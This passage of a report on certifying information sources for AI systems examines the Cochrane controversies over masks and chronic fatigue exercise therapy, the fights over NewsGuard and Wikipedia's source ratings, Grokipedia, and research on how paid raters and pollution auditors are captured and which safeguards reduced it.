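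The board said it acted because of Gøtzsche's behaviour over many years, including his use of Cochrane's name for his personal views, and not because of the HPV article. Gøtzsche said Cochrane was suppressing criticism and had moved too close to industry. The board may well have had good reasons, but it was hard for outsiders to believe the article was irrelevant when the vote came within two months of it. A certifier could avoid some of this suspicion by having an outside panel hear complaints about conduct, especially complaints against someone who has recently criticised its work.

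Later evidence, rather than the expulsion, settled the dispute about the vaccine. In November 2025 Cochrane published two new reviews, one of which included large studies of vaccinated populations. Girls vaccinated by the age of 16 were about 80% less likely to develop cervical cancer, and the reviewers found no support for the serious long-term harms attributed to the vaccine.

### How an unsettled question became "masks don't work"

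Jefferson and colleagues published their update on masks in January 2023. For the row in the table above, they wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". They added that bias in the trials, differences in how researchers measured outcomes, and low mask use made it hard to draw firm conclusions.

Much of the coverage left out the second part. An article reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) lists headlines such as "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing" and "Masks Still Don't Work". Jefferson encouraged this reading. Asked about different types of mask, he replied, "Makes no difference—none of it", according to Scientific American. Even NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, said the review had "reported that masking is not beneficial", though it did mention the authors' cautions.

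In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023), which calls "masks don't work" an inaccurate and misleading interpretation. The trials had tested whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive. The trials could not show whether wearing a mask protects people. In the most heavily weighted trial, 42.3% of the group encouraged to wear masks did so, compared with 13.3% of the other group.

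Suppose a mask cuts the wearer's own risk by 30% and does nothing for anyone else. With the shares above, the average risk would be 0.873 of the unmasked risk in the first group and 0.960 in the second, a ratio of 0.91. So even though the mask cut wearers' risk by 30%, the first group would have only 9% less illness than the second, and that ratio is well within the review's interval of 0.84 to 1.09. The interval also includes no effect, so it doesn't show that masks cut risk by 30%.

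The claim that "masks don't work" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The results were consistent with a range of effects, not just zero, and they measured the effect of being offered a mask rather than wearing one. The claim also covers N95 respirators, which fit more tightly, but the review compared those with surgical masks, never with no mask. None of the comparisons tested a legal mandate.

Defenders of the negative reading have a reasonable argument about consistency. Sensible Medicine's *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco* points out that medicine often abandons a treatment when trials fail to find a benefit, even if the confidence interval leaves room for one. The physician Prasad, in *Update on Cochrane Review of Masks*, adds that when his team examined Cochrane reviews with negative conclusions and wide intervals, it found that readers had always interpreted them as negative except in this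 case. If so, Cochrane gave a politically sensitive result special treatment. But doctors can reasonably stop using an unproven drug without having shown that it does nothing. Whether to require proof before acting depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, which is different for a mask and an operation.

Cochrane's own wording also contributed to the dispute. The abstract said "probably makes little or no difference", while the plain-language summary said "We are uncertain". Under GRADE, the first phrase expresses moderate certainty and the second suggests much less, so each side could quote an official sentence. Soares-Weiser apologised for the wording of the summary and asked the authors to revise both texts. In June 2024 Cochrane dropped the request, concluding that the changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity. In *The Cochrane Editors' comments*, published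 on Trust the Evidence, one of the authors accused the editors of trying to discredit the team. The review and the editor's statement are still online, and a search tool could retrieve either one without the other.

The methods are also open to argument. The health researcher Hilda Bastian notes on her blog, Absolutely Maybe, that pooling trials involves many choices, including which ones to include and how to combine them, and that drawing a conclusion from the pooled results is still subjective. She also warns against dismissing the trials altogether, because critics of masks now rely on them.

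An AI system could easily repeat the newspapers' mistake, since "masks don't work" is shorter than the finding and appears on far more web pages. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition strongly influences models. A model might give the same wrong summary to thousands of people who never open the review. Cochrane's *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* reports that tens of thousands of people now get its plain-language summaries through AI tools, and that many do not click through to the source. To guard against this, a certifier could attach to each disputed claim a list of conclusions that do not follow from it. For the mask finding, the list would include "wearing a mask does not protect the wearer" and "mask mandates have no effect".

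### Exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME/CFS, causes lasting exhaustion that often gets worse after effort. Many patients say that programmes of increasing exercise have harmed them. Cochrane's review nonetheless supports exercise therapy. Its plain-language summary, *Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome*, says that patients who had the therapy "probably have less fatigue" at the end of treatment, but that the long-term benefit and the risk of serious side effects are uncertain.

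Robert Courtney, a patient, filed a formal complaint about the review in 2018. The authors revised it, but the editors did not approve the new version. WAMES's *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome in Cochrane library post* (2018) reproduces a note stating that more work was needed and that the review was "substantially out of date". In October 2019 Cochrane published an amended version anyway and announced a full update, with an independent advisory group of patients, clinicians and researchers, among others, led by Bastian.

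The main scientific problem is that patients in the trials knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue, so their expectations could have affected the results. The trials also differed in whom they admitted. In 2021 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, used GRADE on much the same evidence and rated it low or very low. Cochrane had also used GRADE but rated the short-term effect on fatigue as moderate certainty. One reason for NICE's lower rating was that many trials had not required patients to have the worsening after effort that NICE considers essential to the diagnosis. NICE advised against programmes that increase exercise in fixed steps.

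In December 2024 the advisory group learned from an unsigned email that Cochrane's leaders had cancelled the update, as reported in Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*. The group replied in an open letter that it had supported the project through several unexplained delays, and that nobody had asked for its advice at important points, such as when the editors received the draft protocol. In *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'*, Cochrane says it cancelled the work because there was too little new research and it lacked the resources to oversee the project.

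Patient Safety Learning's *Chronic fatigue syndrome* describes renewed calls to withdraw the review. Cochrane kept it and added an editorial note with a new citation. Bastian, in *Six Months Later*, objects that databases now present the unchanged review as an update. The database entry for *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome* (2019) gives its year as 2024, although the reviewers last searched for studies in May 2014. Software that prioritizes recent evidence would rank this review above many newer ones.

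A lack of new trials may be a good reason not to repeat a review, but objections to how the reviewers graded the existing trials still need an answer. Cochrane could have asked a new team to regrade those trials, which would have taken much less work than a full update. A certifier should base a claim's expiry date on the date of the last search, and an editorial note should not postpone it. If nobody has reviewed the claim by then, its status should automatically change to "expired".

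### Lost funding and suspect trials

Cochrane is short of resources. In March 2023 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research ended its core funding for the Cochrane review groups based in the UK, which had organised and edited a large share of the reviews. Many groups closed or merged, and Cochrane moved more of the editing to a central team. Cochrane earns much of its central income from Wiley, which publishes and sells the Cochrane Library. This makes free access expensive for Cochrane and gives it a reason to welcome new customers such as AI companies.

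Some published trials contain fabricated data, and a journal can take years to retract one. Under a policy introduced in 2021, Cochrane's review authors must investigate serious doubts about whether a study's data can be trusted, even if no journal has retracted it. They leave the study out of the analysis until someone resolves the doubts. This takes time, and it may sometimes exclude an honest trial whose authors don't answer emails. It is still better than waiting for a retraction, because AI systems are poor at recognising retracted papers.

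### What Cochrane allows AI to do

Software could reduce the work of screening studies and extracting data. Cochrane and three similar organisations jointly published *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), which holds a review's human authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. People must oversee the software, and the review's authors must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement. Developers should publish enough about their tools for reviewers to decide whether to use them.

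Cochrane is also testing commercial tools in its own reviews. It asked the developers to declare their funding and interests. It would have preferred open-source software, but only one of the seven finalists was open source, and it could not extract data. Cochrane pays the selected developers a small sum so that it can hold them to a legally binding contract. It is sensible for Cochrane to pay the companies it evaluates rather than take their money.

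AI developers can license the reviews through Wiley. In April 2025 Wiley announced that anyone who trains or runs an AI system on its content needs a licence (Buntz, 2025). A listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for software and data, offers the Cochrane Library for "training and optimizing AI models". The listing doesn't show that anyone has bought the reviews for training, but at least one company has licensed them for answering questions. In early March 2026 the medical AI platform OpenEvidence announced that it had added Wiley's content (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Cochrane says the agreement includes its full database of reviews, and that more than 40% of US physicians use the platform.

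Soares-Weiser, now Cochrane's chief executive, hopes the agreement will help ensure that AI tools rely on the best evidence. But tools with access to that evidence can still misreport it. OpenEvidence could retrieve the mask review and leave out the confidence interval, or retrieve the exercise review and date it to 2024. A certifier that licensed its claims could require every answer to keep the certainty rating, the scope and the date of the last search, and could test a sample of answers to see whether developers comply.

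## What has happened to those who rate sources for algorithms?

Cochrane writes for doctors and patients, and AI companies have only recently become its customers. Other organisations set out to tell software which sources to prefer, mostly by rating whole publishers rather than single pages. Their history is the best available guide to how a certifier for AI might be treated.

### YouTube's labels for health channels

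During the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube wanted criteria for choosing which health channels to promote. In 2021 the National Academy of Medicine convened an independent advisory group to write them. Google, which owns YouTube, supported both that work and a second phase, according to the Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2022).

Kington and colleagues (2021) set out three principles in *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*. A credible source bases its information on science, limits the influence of money and other biases, and is open about its limitations and mistakes. No platform could investigate every channel on these points, so Kington and colleagues relied on others' existing checks. *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media, Phase 2* says that the first phase covered only American nonprofit and government bodies with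 established vetting. In practice, this favoured accredited hospitals and universities, academic journals and public agencies.

In July 2021 YouTube began labeling videos from such institutions and showing them in a separate row above the other results for many health searches. Individual doctors and nurses became eligible in October 2022, when the second phase extended the criteria and YouTube invited licensed professionals to apply. The National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information on Digital Platforms* notes that the World Health Organization has encouraged other countries to adopt the principles.

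One objection is that the label applies to the institution, not to what it publishes. Accreditation shows that a hospital meets standards for treating patients, which is some reason to trust its videos, but it doesn't involve checking them. The second-phase paper acknowledges that platforms may also need to assess content.

Preferring public agencies has a more serious weakness. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although large studies have found no link. A platform that trusts an agency because it is a public body will keep promoting it after new leaders contradict the evidence. A certifier would need a way to suspend a government source, and using it would put the certifier in direct conflict with the government.

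Critics of YouTube's health policies have mostly attacked its removal of videos rather than these labels. In September 2025 Google's parent company told the House Judiciary Committee that it would let people rejoin YouTube if they had been banned under old rules about COVID-19 and elections. Labelling some channels harms the others less than banning them would, although channels that appear below the labelled row presumably lose some viewers.

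### How NewsGuard scores a news site

NewsGuard is a New York company that the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018. It publishes low scores as well as high ones, and it rates sites that never asked for a rating. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives the total as 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites. Its analysts apply nine criteria, which NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* explains in detail:

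| What the site should do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing significant false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
| Correct errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handle the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Label advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveal who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
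| Name its writers and give contact or biographical details | 5 |

For each criterion, NewsGuard gives a site all of the points or none. It concedes that this can make scores less precise but considers partial credit unworkable for people who rate thousands of sites. It calls any site that scores below 60 unreliable.

The weights can put a misleading site above an accurate one. A site that regularly misled its readers would lose 22 points for that and probably another 18 for irresponsible reporting, but if it met every other criterion it would score 60, which is "credible with exceptions". An accurate site that published no corrections, mixed opinion with news, hid its owner and editor, and didn't label its advertising would score 55 and count as unreliable. Few real sites will match the first description, because those that publish serious falsehoods usually leave them uncorrected too. Still,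 an AI developer who wants to avoid false statements should look at the separate criteria as well as the total.

NewsGuard asks a site for comment before failing it on any criterion, and publishes the relevant replies beside the score. It says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

The company earns money from reader subscriptions and from licensing its data to businesses. Advertisers use the scores to keep their ads off sites that could embarrass them. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* offers AI developers the scores, to help them choose training data and avoid citing unreliable sites, and a regularly updated list of false claims. NewsGuard's *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) describes an arrangement in which Microsoft's chatbot could use both.

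NewsGuard has also announced its own AI news service and promises to split the revenue with every publisher the service cites. ABC 17 News quotes the chief executive of The Atlantic saying that his magazine is a partner. This may be a fair way to pay for journalism, but NewsGuard will share income with some of the publishers it rates. A publisher with a low score could reasonably object to that, even if the money never influences the analysts.

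### Are the ratings politically biased?

On average, NewsGuard gives right-leaning sites lower scores than left-leaning ones. Critics take this as proof of bias, but the gap could also come from differences between the sites. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examined how complete and stable the whole database was. According to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), the database covered more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. American sources averaged 57 points, against 77 for German ones. In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources scored nearly twice as high as right-leaning ones, and the United States showed a similar pattern.

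The researchers checked by hand, in the United States, Britain and Germany, whether NewsGuard could have produced such a gap by picking out bad conservative sites and overlooking bad liberal ones. They found that it had missed almost no news site with substantial traffic, and that the missing sites did not lean in one direction. Lühring thinks bias against conservatives is unlikely, and attributes the American gap to the many small, highly partisan sites on the right that lack ordinary editorial practices. The ratings had also stayed fairly stable since 2022.

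Other experts give news sites scores similar to NewsGuard's. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. NewsGuard's scores are therefore unlikely to depend on the whims of a few analysts. The agreement is weaker evidence against political bias, because journalists and fact-checkers could share a political outlook and make the same mistakes. A better test for bias would have analysts judge articles without knowing who published them. Ratings by politically balanced groups of ordinary readers would be another check.

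In its defence, NewsGuard points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. NewsGuard picked these pairs itself, so they show only that its scores don't simply follow ideology. NewsGuard also has critics on the left. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued it for defamation in 2023, but a federal court dismissed the case in March 2025 because it considered the ratings protected opinion.

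Another complaint is that NewsGuard takes too little notice of politics. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that both experts and ordinary users often consider a site's political alignment when they judge its reliability. The paper suggests that companies such as NewsGuard leave alignment out because looking neutral is good for business. NewsGuard records the political orientation of sites in its database but leaves it out of their scores. This seems right for a certifier too. Readers may want to know that a site is partisan, but a certifier that subtracted points for partisanship would be politically biased by definition, as its critics charge.

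Lühring and colleagues warn that researchers who reduce the scores to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" can get very different results as the database changes, because a small revision can move a site from one category to the other. They recommend using the full score where possible. Their warning applies directly to AI.

### The government goes after the customers

Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating, began accusing NewsGuard of bias in 2022 and lobbied Republicans to investigate it. The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry in June 2024 under James Comer, who later investigated the National Academies' climate review. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Microsoft about its support for NewsGuard. The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* reports that Microsoft then removed some references to the ratings from a search tool for students.

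The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had much stronger powers. On 20 May 2025 it demanded documents from NewsGuard covering its entire history, including its methods, finances, customers' names and correspondence with customers. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written in 2024 that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media.

Ferguson's legal theory in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* is that advertisers and their agencies may have agreed to use certain lists of unsuitable sites, and that such an agreement among competitors can break the law. As evidence that NewsGuard had not been singled out, he notes that it was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands.

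The theory has some merit. If the largest advertising agencies agreed to follow one list, a publisher on it could lose much of its income at once, however carefully the list was made. But NewsGuard told the regulator that it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep advertisements off unsuitable sites. Ferguson had also complained that NewsGuard seemed to give a "free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, which is an objection to its judgements and has little to do with competition.

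The FTC also acted when Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the world's largest advertising companies, needed its approval to merge. The first draft of its conditions restricted the use of ratings that reflected a publisher's political views. The final order, of September 2025, also covers judgements about the "veracity of news reporting" and about journalistic standards, which closely describes NewsGuard's product. NewsGuard complained that the FTC made this change at Newsmax's urging.

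NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for protected speech. By then it had handed over more than 41,000 pages, and its legal costs had reached nearly 30% of its revenue from the advertising service. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one side alleges suppression of conservative speech and the other alleges a vindictive use of power. In March, Ferguson refused to withdraw the demand for documents.

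A month later the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the agency had just settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, which may not steer advertising by ratings of accuracy or journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC told the court that the settlement had resolved its concerns about NewsGuard. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse by closing off more of its customers. According to Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit Media Matters for America*, the FTC also withdrew its demand to the Global Disinformation Index, another organisation that rated sites for advertisers.

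Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the costs of the investigation restrict its speech (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). On 6 October 2026 the appeals judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

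The FTC made NewsGuard's ratings harder to sell without having to show that any of them was wrong. It did so by dealing with four advertising groups that had little reason to risk a merger or a lawsuit for NewsGuard's sake. A certifier for AI would be even more exposed to this tactic if it depended on a handful of AI developers, most of which also need things from governments.

### Certifying the newsroom and not the news

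The Journalism Trust Initiative assesses how news organisations are run and does not judge their stories. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation based in Paris, started it in 2018 and published its standard in 2019 through the European Committee for Standardization. A news organisation answers questions about its ownership, sources of income, rules for corrections and safeguards for editorial independence, then publishes the answers. If it wants a certificate, an outside auditor checks whether it does what it claims. The European Union and private donors have helped fund the project, and publishers pay for their own audits.

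Reporters Without Borders says that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, uses the certificates as one signal when it ranks news, but it is unclear how much they affect the rankings. The standard does not bar partisan outlets from qualifying.

The scheme has drawn far fewer political attacks than NewsGuard, and for years hardly anyone outside journalism noticed it. This changed in France in November 2025, when President Emmanuel Macron spoke in favour of having media professionals award a label to trustworthy news organisations. The scheme was the obvious model. Right-wing politicians and outlets controlled by the conservative businessman Vincent Bolloré accused Macron of planning a "ministry of truth". He replied that the state would not award any label.

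The critics had a stronger argument against the scheme's owner than against its standard. Reporters Without Borders had gone to France's highest administrative court over the lack of political balance on CNews, one of Bolloré's channels, and in 2024 the court ordered the broadcasting regulator to reconsider the matter. The organisation may well have been right, but CNews could hardly be expected to accept certification from an organisation that had taken legal action over its programmes. A certifier should probably not belong to an organisation that campaigns on the same subject.

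### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list rating several hundred sources they have repeatedly argued about. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus" and "generally unreliable". Two lower ratings are "deprecated", which means editors should almost never cite the source, and "blacklisted", which means the software blocks links to it.

Anyone can open a discussion on a noticeboard. Editors cite examples of good and bad reporting. For an important decision, they hold a formal request for comment, which usually lasts about a month. An editor who took no part then records the outcome, giving more weight to good arguments than to the number of people on each side. The list links to all these discussions, so a reader can see why a source has its rating and who argued for it.

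The ratings can also vary by subject. Editors treat Fox News as generally reliable on most topics but unreliable on politics and science. In 2024 they rated the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. A rating by subject is more precise than NewsGuard's single score and would be more useful to an AI system that answers questions on many subjects.

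Nobody buys these ratings. Donations pay for Wikipedia's servers and staff, and the editors are unpaid. They wrote the list for each other, but it affects AI systems indirectly because language models are trained partly on Wikipedia's text. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) notes that Wikipedia accounted for about 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When editors stop citing a newspaper, it has less influence on the articles and therefore on the models.

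The editors in these discussions are self-selected volunteers, not a cross-section of the public, and conservatives argue that this biases the results. In August 2025 Comer and another Republican, Nancy Mace, asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, for documents about organised attempts to manipulate articles. They cited reports of anti-Israel and pro-Russian editing, and asked for information that could identify certain editors. In October Cruz sent a letter criticising the source list itself for rating several liberal outlets above conservative ones. Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia, has also called for an end to its source blacklists.

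Coordinated editing is a danger for an open system, so part of the inquiry was reasonable. The request for editors' identities is more worrying, because many editors use pseudonyms and some would stop taking part in disputes about sources if a congressional committee might learn their names. A certifier that named its experts from the start would lose some candidates but would not have to keep anyone's identity secret.

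### Grokipedia builds a rival

Elon Musk instead built a competitor. His company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 and presented it as an answer to Wikipedia's political bias. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses their sources. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues posted their comparison of the two encyclopedias in December 2025 and published a much larger version in October 2026. The larger version covers 1,000 subjects whose Wikipedia articles are among the most frequently revised, and almost 600,000 citations. A language model sorted each citation into one of eight source types, and people checked a sample.

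Journalism made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while academic sources made up about 27% of Wikipedia's and about 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to think tanks and non-profit groups was 2.7 times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and the share to material such as personal blogs and social media posts was 4.9 times as large. In the average article on history and society, academic sources made up 36% of Wikipedia's citations and 14% of Grokipedia's. The two encyclopedias used nearly the same mix of sources in their articles on Switzerland and the iPod, and differed most in those on the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War.

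These figures describe types of source, not accuracy. A government table can be a better source for a population figure than a journal article. The sample is made up of the pages that Wikipedia's editors have worked on most, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Some citations are also hard to classify. When two AI models disagreed about a citation's type, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time.

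Earlier research is mixed. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found that Grokipedia cites more sources that Wikipedia lists as generally unreliable. This will not persuade someone who thinks the list is biased, since Grokipedia exists partly to get away from such judgements. The same study found more academic sites among Grokipedia's most-cited domains, which seems to contradict the newer study. But Triedman and Mantzarlis counted the most-cited websites, while the newer study classified every citation, including books with no link.

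Other AI systems have begun to use Grokipedia. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions, some of them about Iranian institutions. That month The Verge reported that Ahrefs, a search analytics company, had found Grokipedia among the sources for about 263,000 of 13.6 million ChatGPT answers, or roughly 2%, while English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million. Newer models may cite different sources.

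Even 2% matters because a chatbot that retrieves both Grokipedia and Wikipedia may treat one text as two sources that agree. A third of Grokipedia's articles closely resemble Wikipedia's, according to a study by Mohammadi and Yasseri that Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite. Where Grokipedia has rewritten an article, the chatbot could repeat a claim that no person has checked. Competition from Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia, though. Across 1.4 million biographies, Leung and Strumpf found that Wikipedia pages with a Grokipedia counterpart afterwards attracted more human editing, especially where the two versions differed most.

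### Why some schemes drew less fire

Schemes that only award a mark of approval have met less resistance than those that publish failures. YouTube labels health channels that qualify, and the Journalism Trust Initiative certifies newsrooms that apply. NewsGuard and Wikipedia's editors publicly name publishers they judge unreliable, whether or not those publishers agreed to be rated. A publisher can lose advertising or readers after a low rating, so it has a strong reason to fight back, and Newsmax had enough political influence to do so effectively.

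NewsGuard publishes its criteria, asks for comment and explains its scores, and the best independent study found bias unlikely. Wikipedia's editors argue in public. The same politicians still investigated both, complaining mainly that conservative outlets came out worse. Transparency may have helped persuade judges and researchers, but there is no good evidence that people on the left and right trust any of these schemes equally.

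There are few cases to go on, and the Journalism Trust Initiative may have escaped attack simply because its certificates had little effect. The row in France broke out when a president seemed ready to give such labels more importance. If AI developers restricted their systems to certified sources, even a certifier that published only approvals would face the same problem, because a publisher without a certificate would disappear from the answers and have as much reason to fight as Newsmax did.

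## How are certifying bodies captured, and which safeguards work?

Wikipedia's editors and NewsGuard have had to defend their judgements in public. A certifier could avoid such disputes by giving a powerful client or government the judgements it wants. Outsiders might never notice, because an honest panel could have reached the same conclusions.

One way to tell capture from honest agreement is to keep the evidence the same and change the interests at stake. If a body's judgements shift when it gets a new source of income, or when its experts learn which company a claim concerns, something other than the evidence is affecting them. If the judgements don't shift, honest agreement is more likely. When someone can measure the truth later, the body's errors also help distinguish the two, since honest mistakes shouldn't all favour the same party.

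### When the judged pay the judge

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

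A change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why S&P's ratings caught up. They rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The comparison doesn't show which ratings predicted defaults better. S&P may have been too harsh before, but it would be odd if it had been too harsh only on the bonds it later had an incentive to rate higher.

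The two agencies agreed most closely when they had the same conflict of interest, so anyone who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would have trusted them most when both had a reason to be biased.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that having issuers pay for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the ratings put securities in roughly the right order, though they could still all have been too high.

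Charging investors instead of bond issuers may only replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want such bonds but must set aside more capital if the rating is low. An agency's owners can also affect its ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's was more generous than S&P to important companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had invested.

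AI developers have a much larger stake in claims about how much electricity AI uses, whether it destroys jobs, and whether their products are safe than in claims about glaciers. They would also like a certifier to approve the publishers whose archives they have licensed. A certifier could follow the example of Cochrane's ban on industry money and refuse its clients' money for certifying any claim about their business. It could also check regularly whether publishers with licensing deals get better ratings than similar publishers without them.

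### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on safeguards comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

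Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements.
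- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but surprise checks found 59% of readings above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of readings from the surprise checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

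The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, which makes the trial a good test for capture. Under the reform, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. Differences in skill or honesty between firms can't explain the gap, so the old incentives must have distorted their reports.

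Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The regulator later adopted much of the reform. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* describes a 2015 scheme with random allocation, a set fee and rechecks.

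A certifier could copy most of the Gujarat design by assigning auditors to publishers at random, paying them a flat fee, and having a second team repeat one audit in five. But the Gujarat researchers could check audits with instruments, usually within a couple of weeks. A second panel looking at a disputed medical claim might repeat the first panel's mistake. Rechecks would work best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether the auditors searched the databases they listed and copied the figures correctly.

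### A few large clients

A client can influence a certifier without asking for anything if the certifier's managers know they depend on the client's business. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

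If five AI developers each paid a fifth of a certifier's budget, losing one could force it to dismiss a fifth of its staff. Limiting each client's share helps only if the clients act independently. They may all prefer a certifier that avoids politically dangerous subjects, for example, because each needs government contracts and permits. Money from governments and donors can raise the same doubts about independence, as with the threat to the National Academies' federal funding and the Academies' Sackler donations.

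A central pool would help here as well. Each developer would pay by a fixed formula, perhaps under a multi-year contract, so it couldn't cut its payment after an unwelcome judgement. But in Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool, and the law required the plants to submit audits. Developers who join a certifier voluntarily can leave when their contracts end.

### Who appoints the judges

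In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. He used an accusation of capture to justify this, saying the committee had too many conflicts of interest, and then chose the new members himself.

The safeguard was the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be balanced. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy concluded that Kennedy had broken the Act and chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 appointees and set aside the new committee's votes, including one to weaken the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis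 B.

In January the CDC had announced a cut in the number of routine childhood vaccines, and Murphy blocked that too. According to Techdirt, a technology news site strongly critical of Kennedy, there was no sign that even Kennedy's own committee had asked for it.

In *Murphy's Law*, Turley (2026) criticises the ruling and notes that the Supreme Court had already rebuked Murphy twice over immigration cases. Those rebukes don't show whether the committee was balanced. In October, the appeal court's chief judge, David Barron, raised a more specific problem when he said the order contained no explanation of why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. The government had appealed only that part of the ruling, and no decision had been reported by early December.

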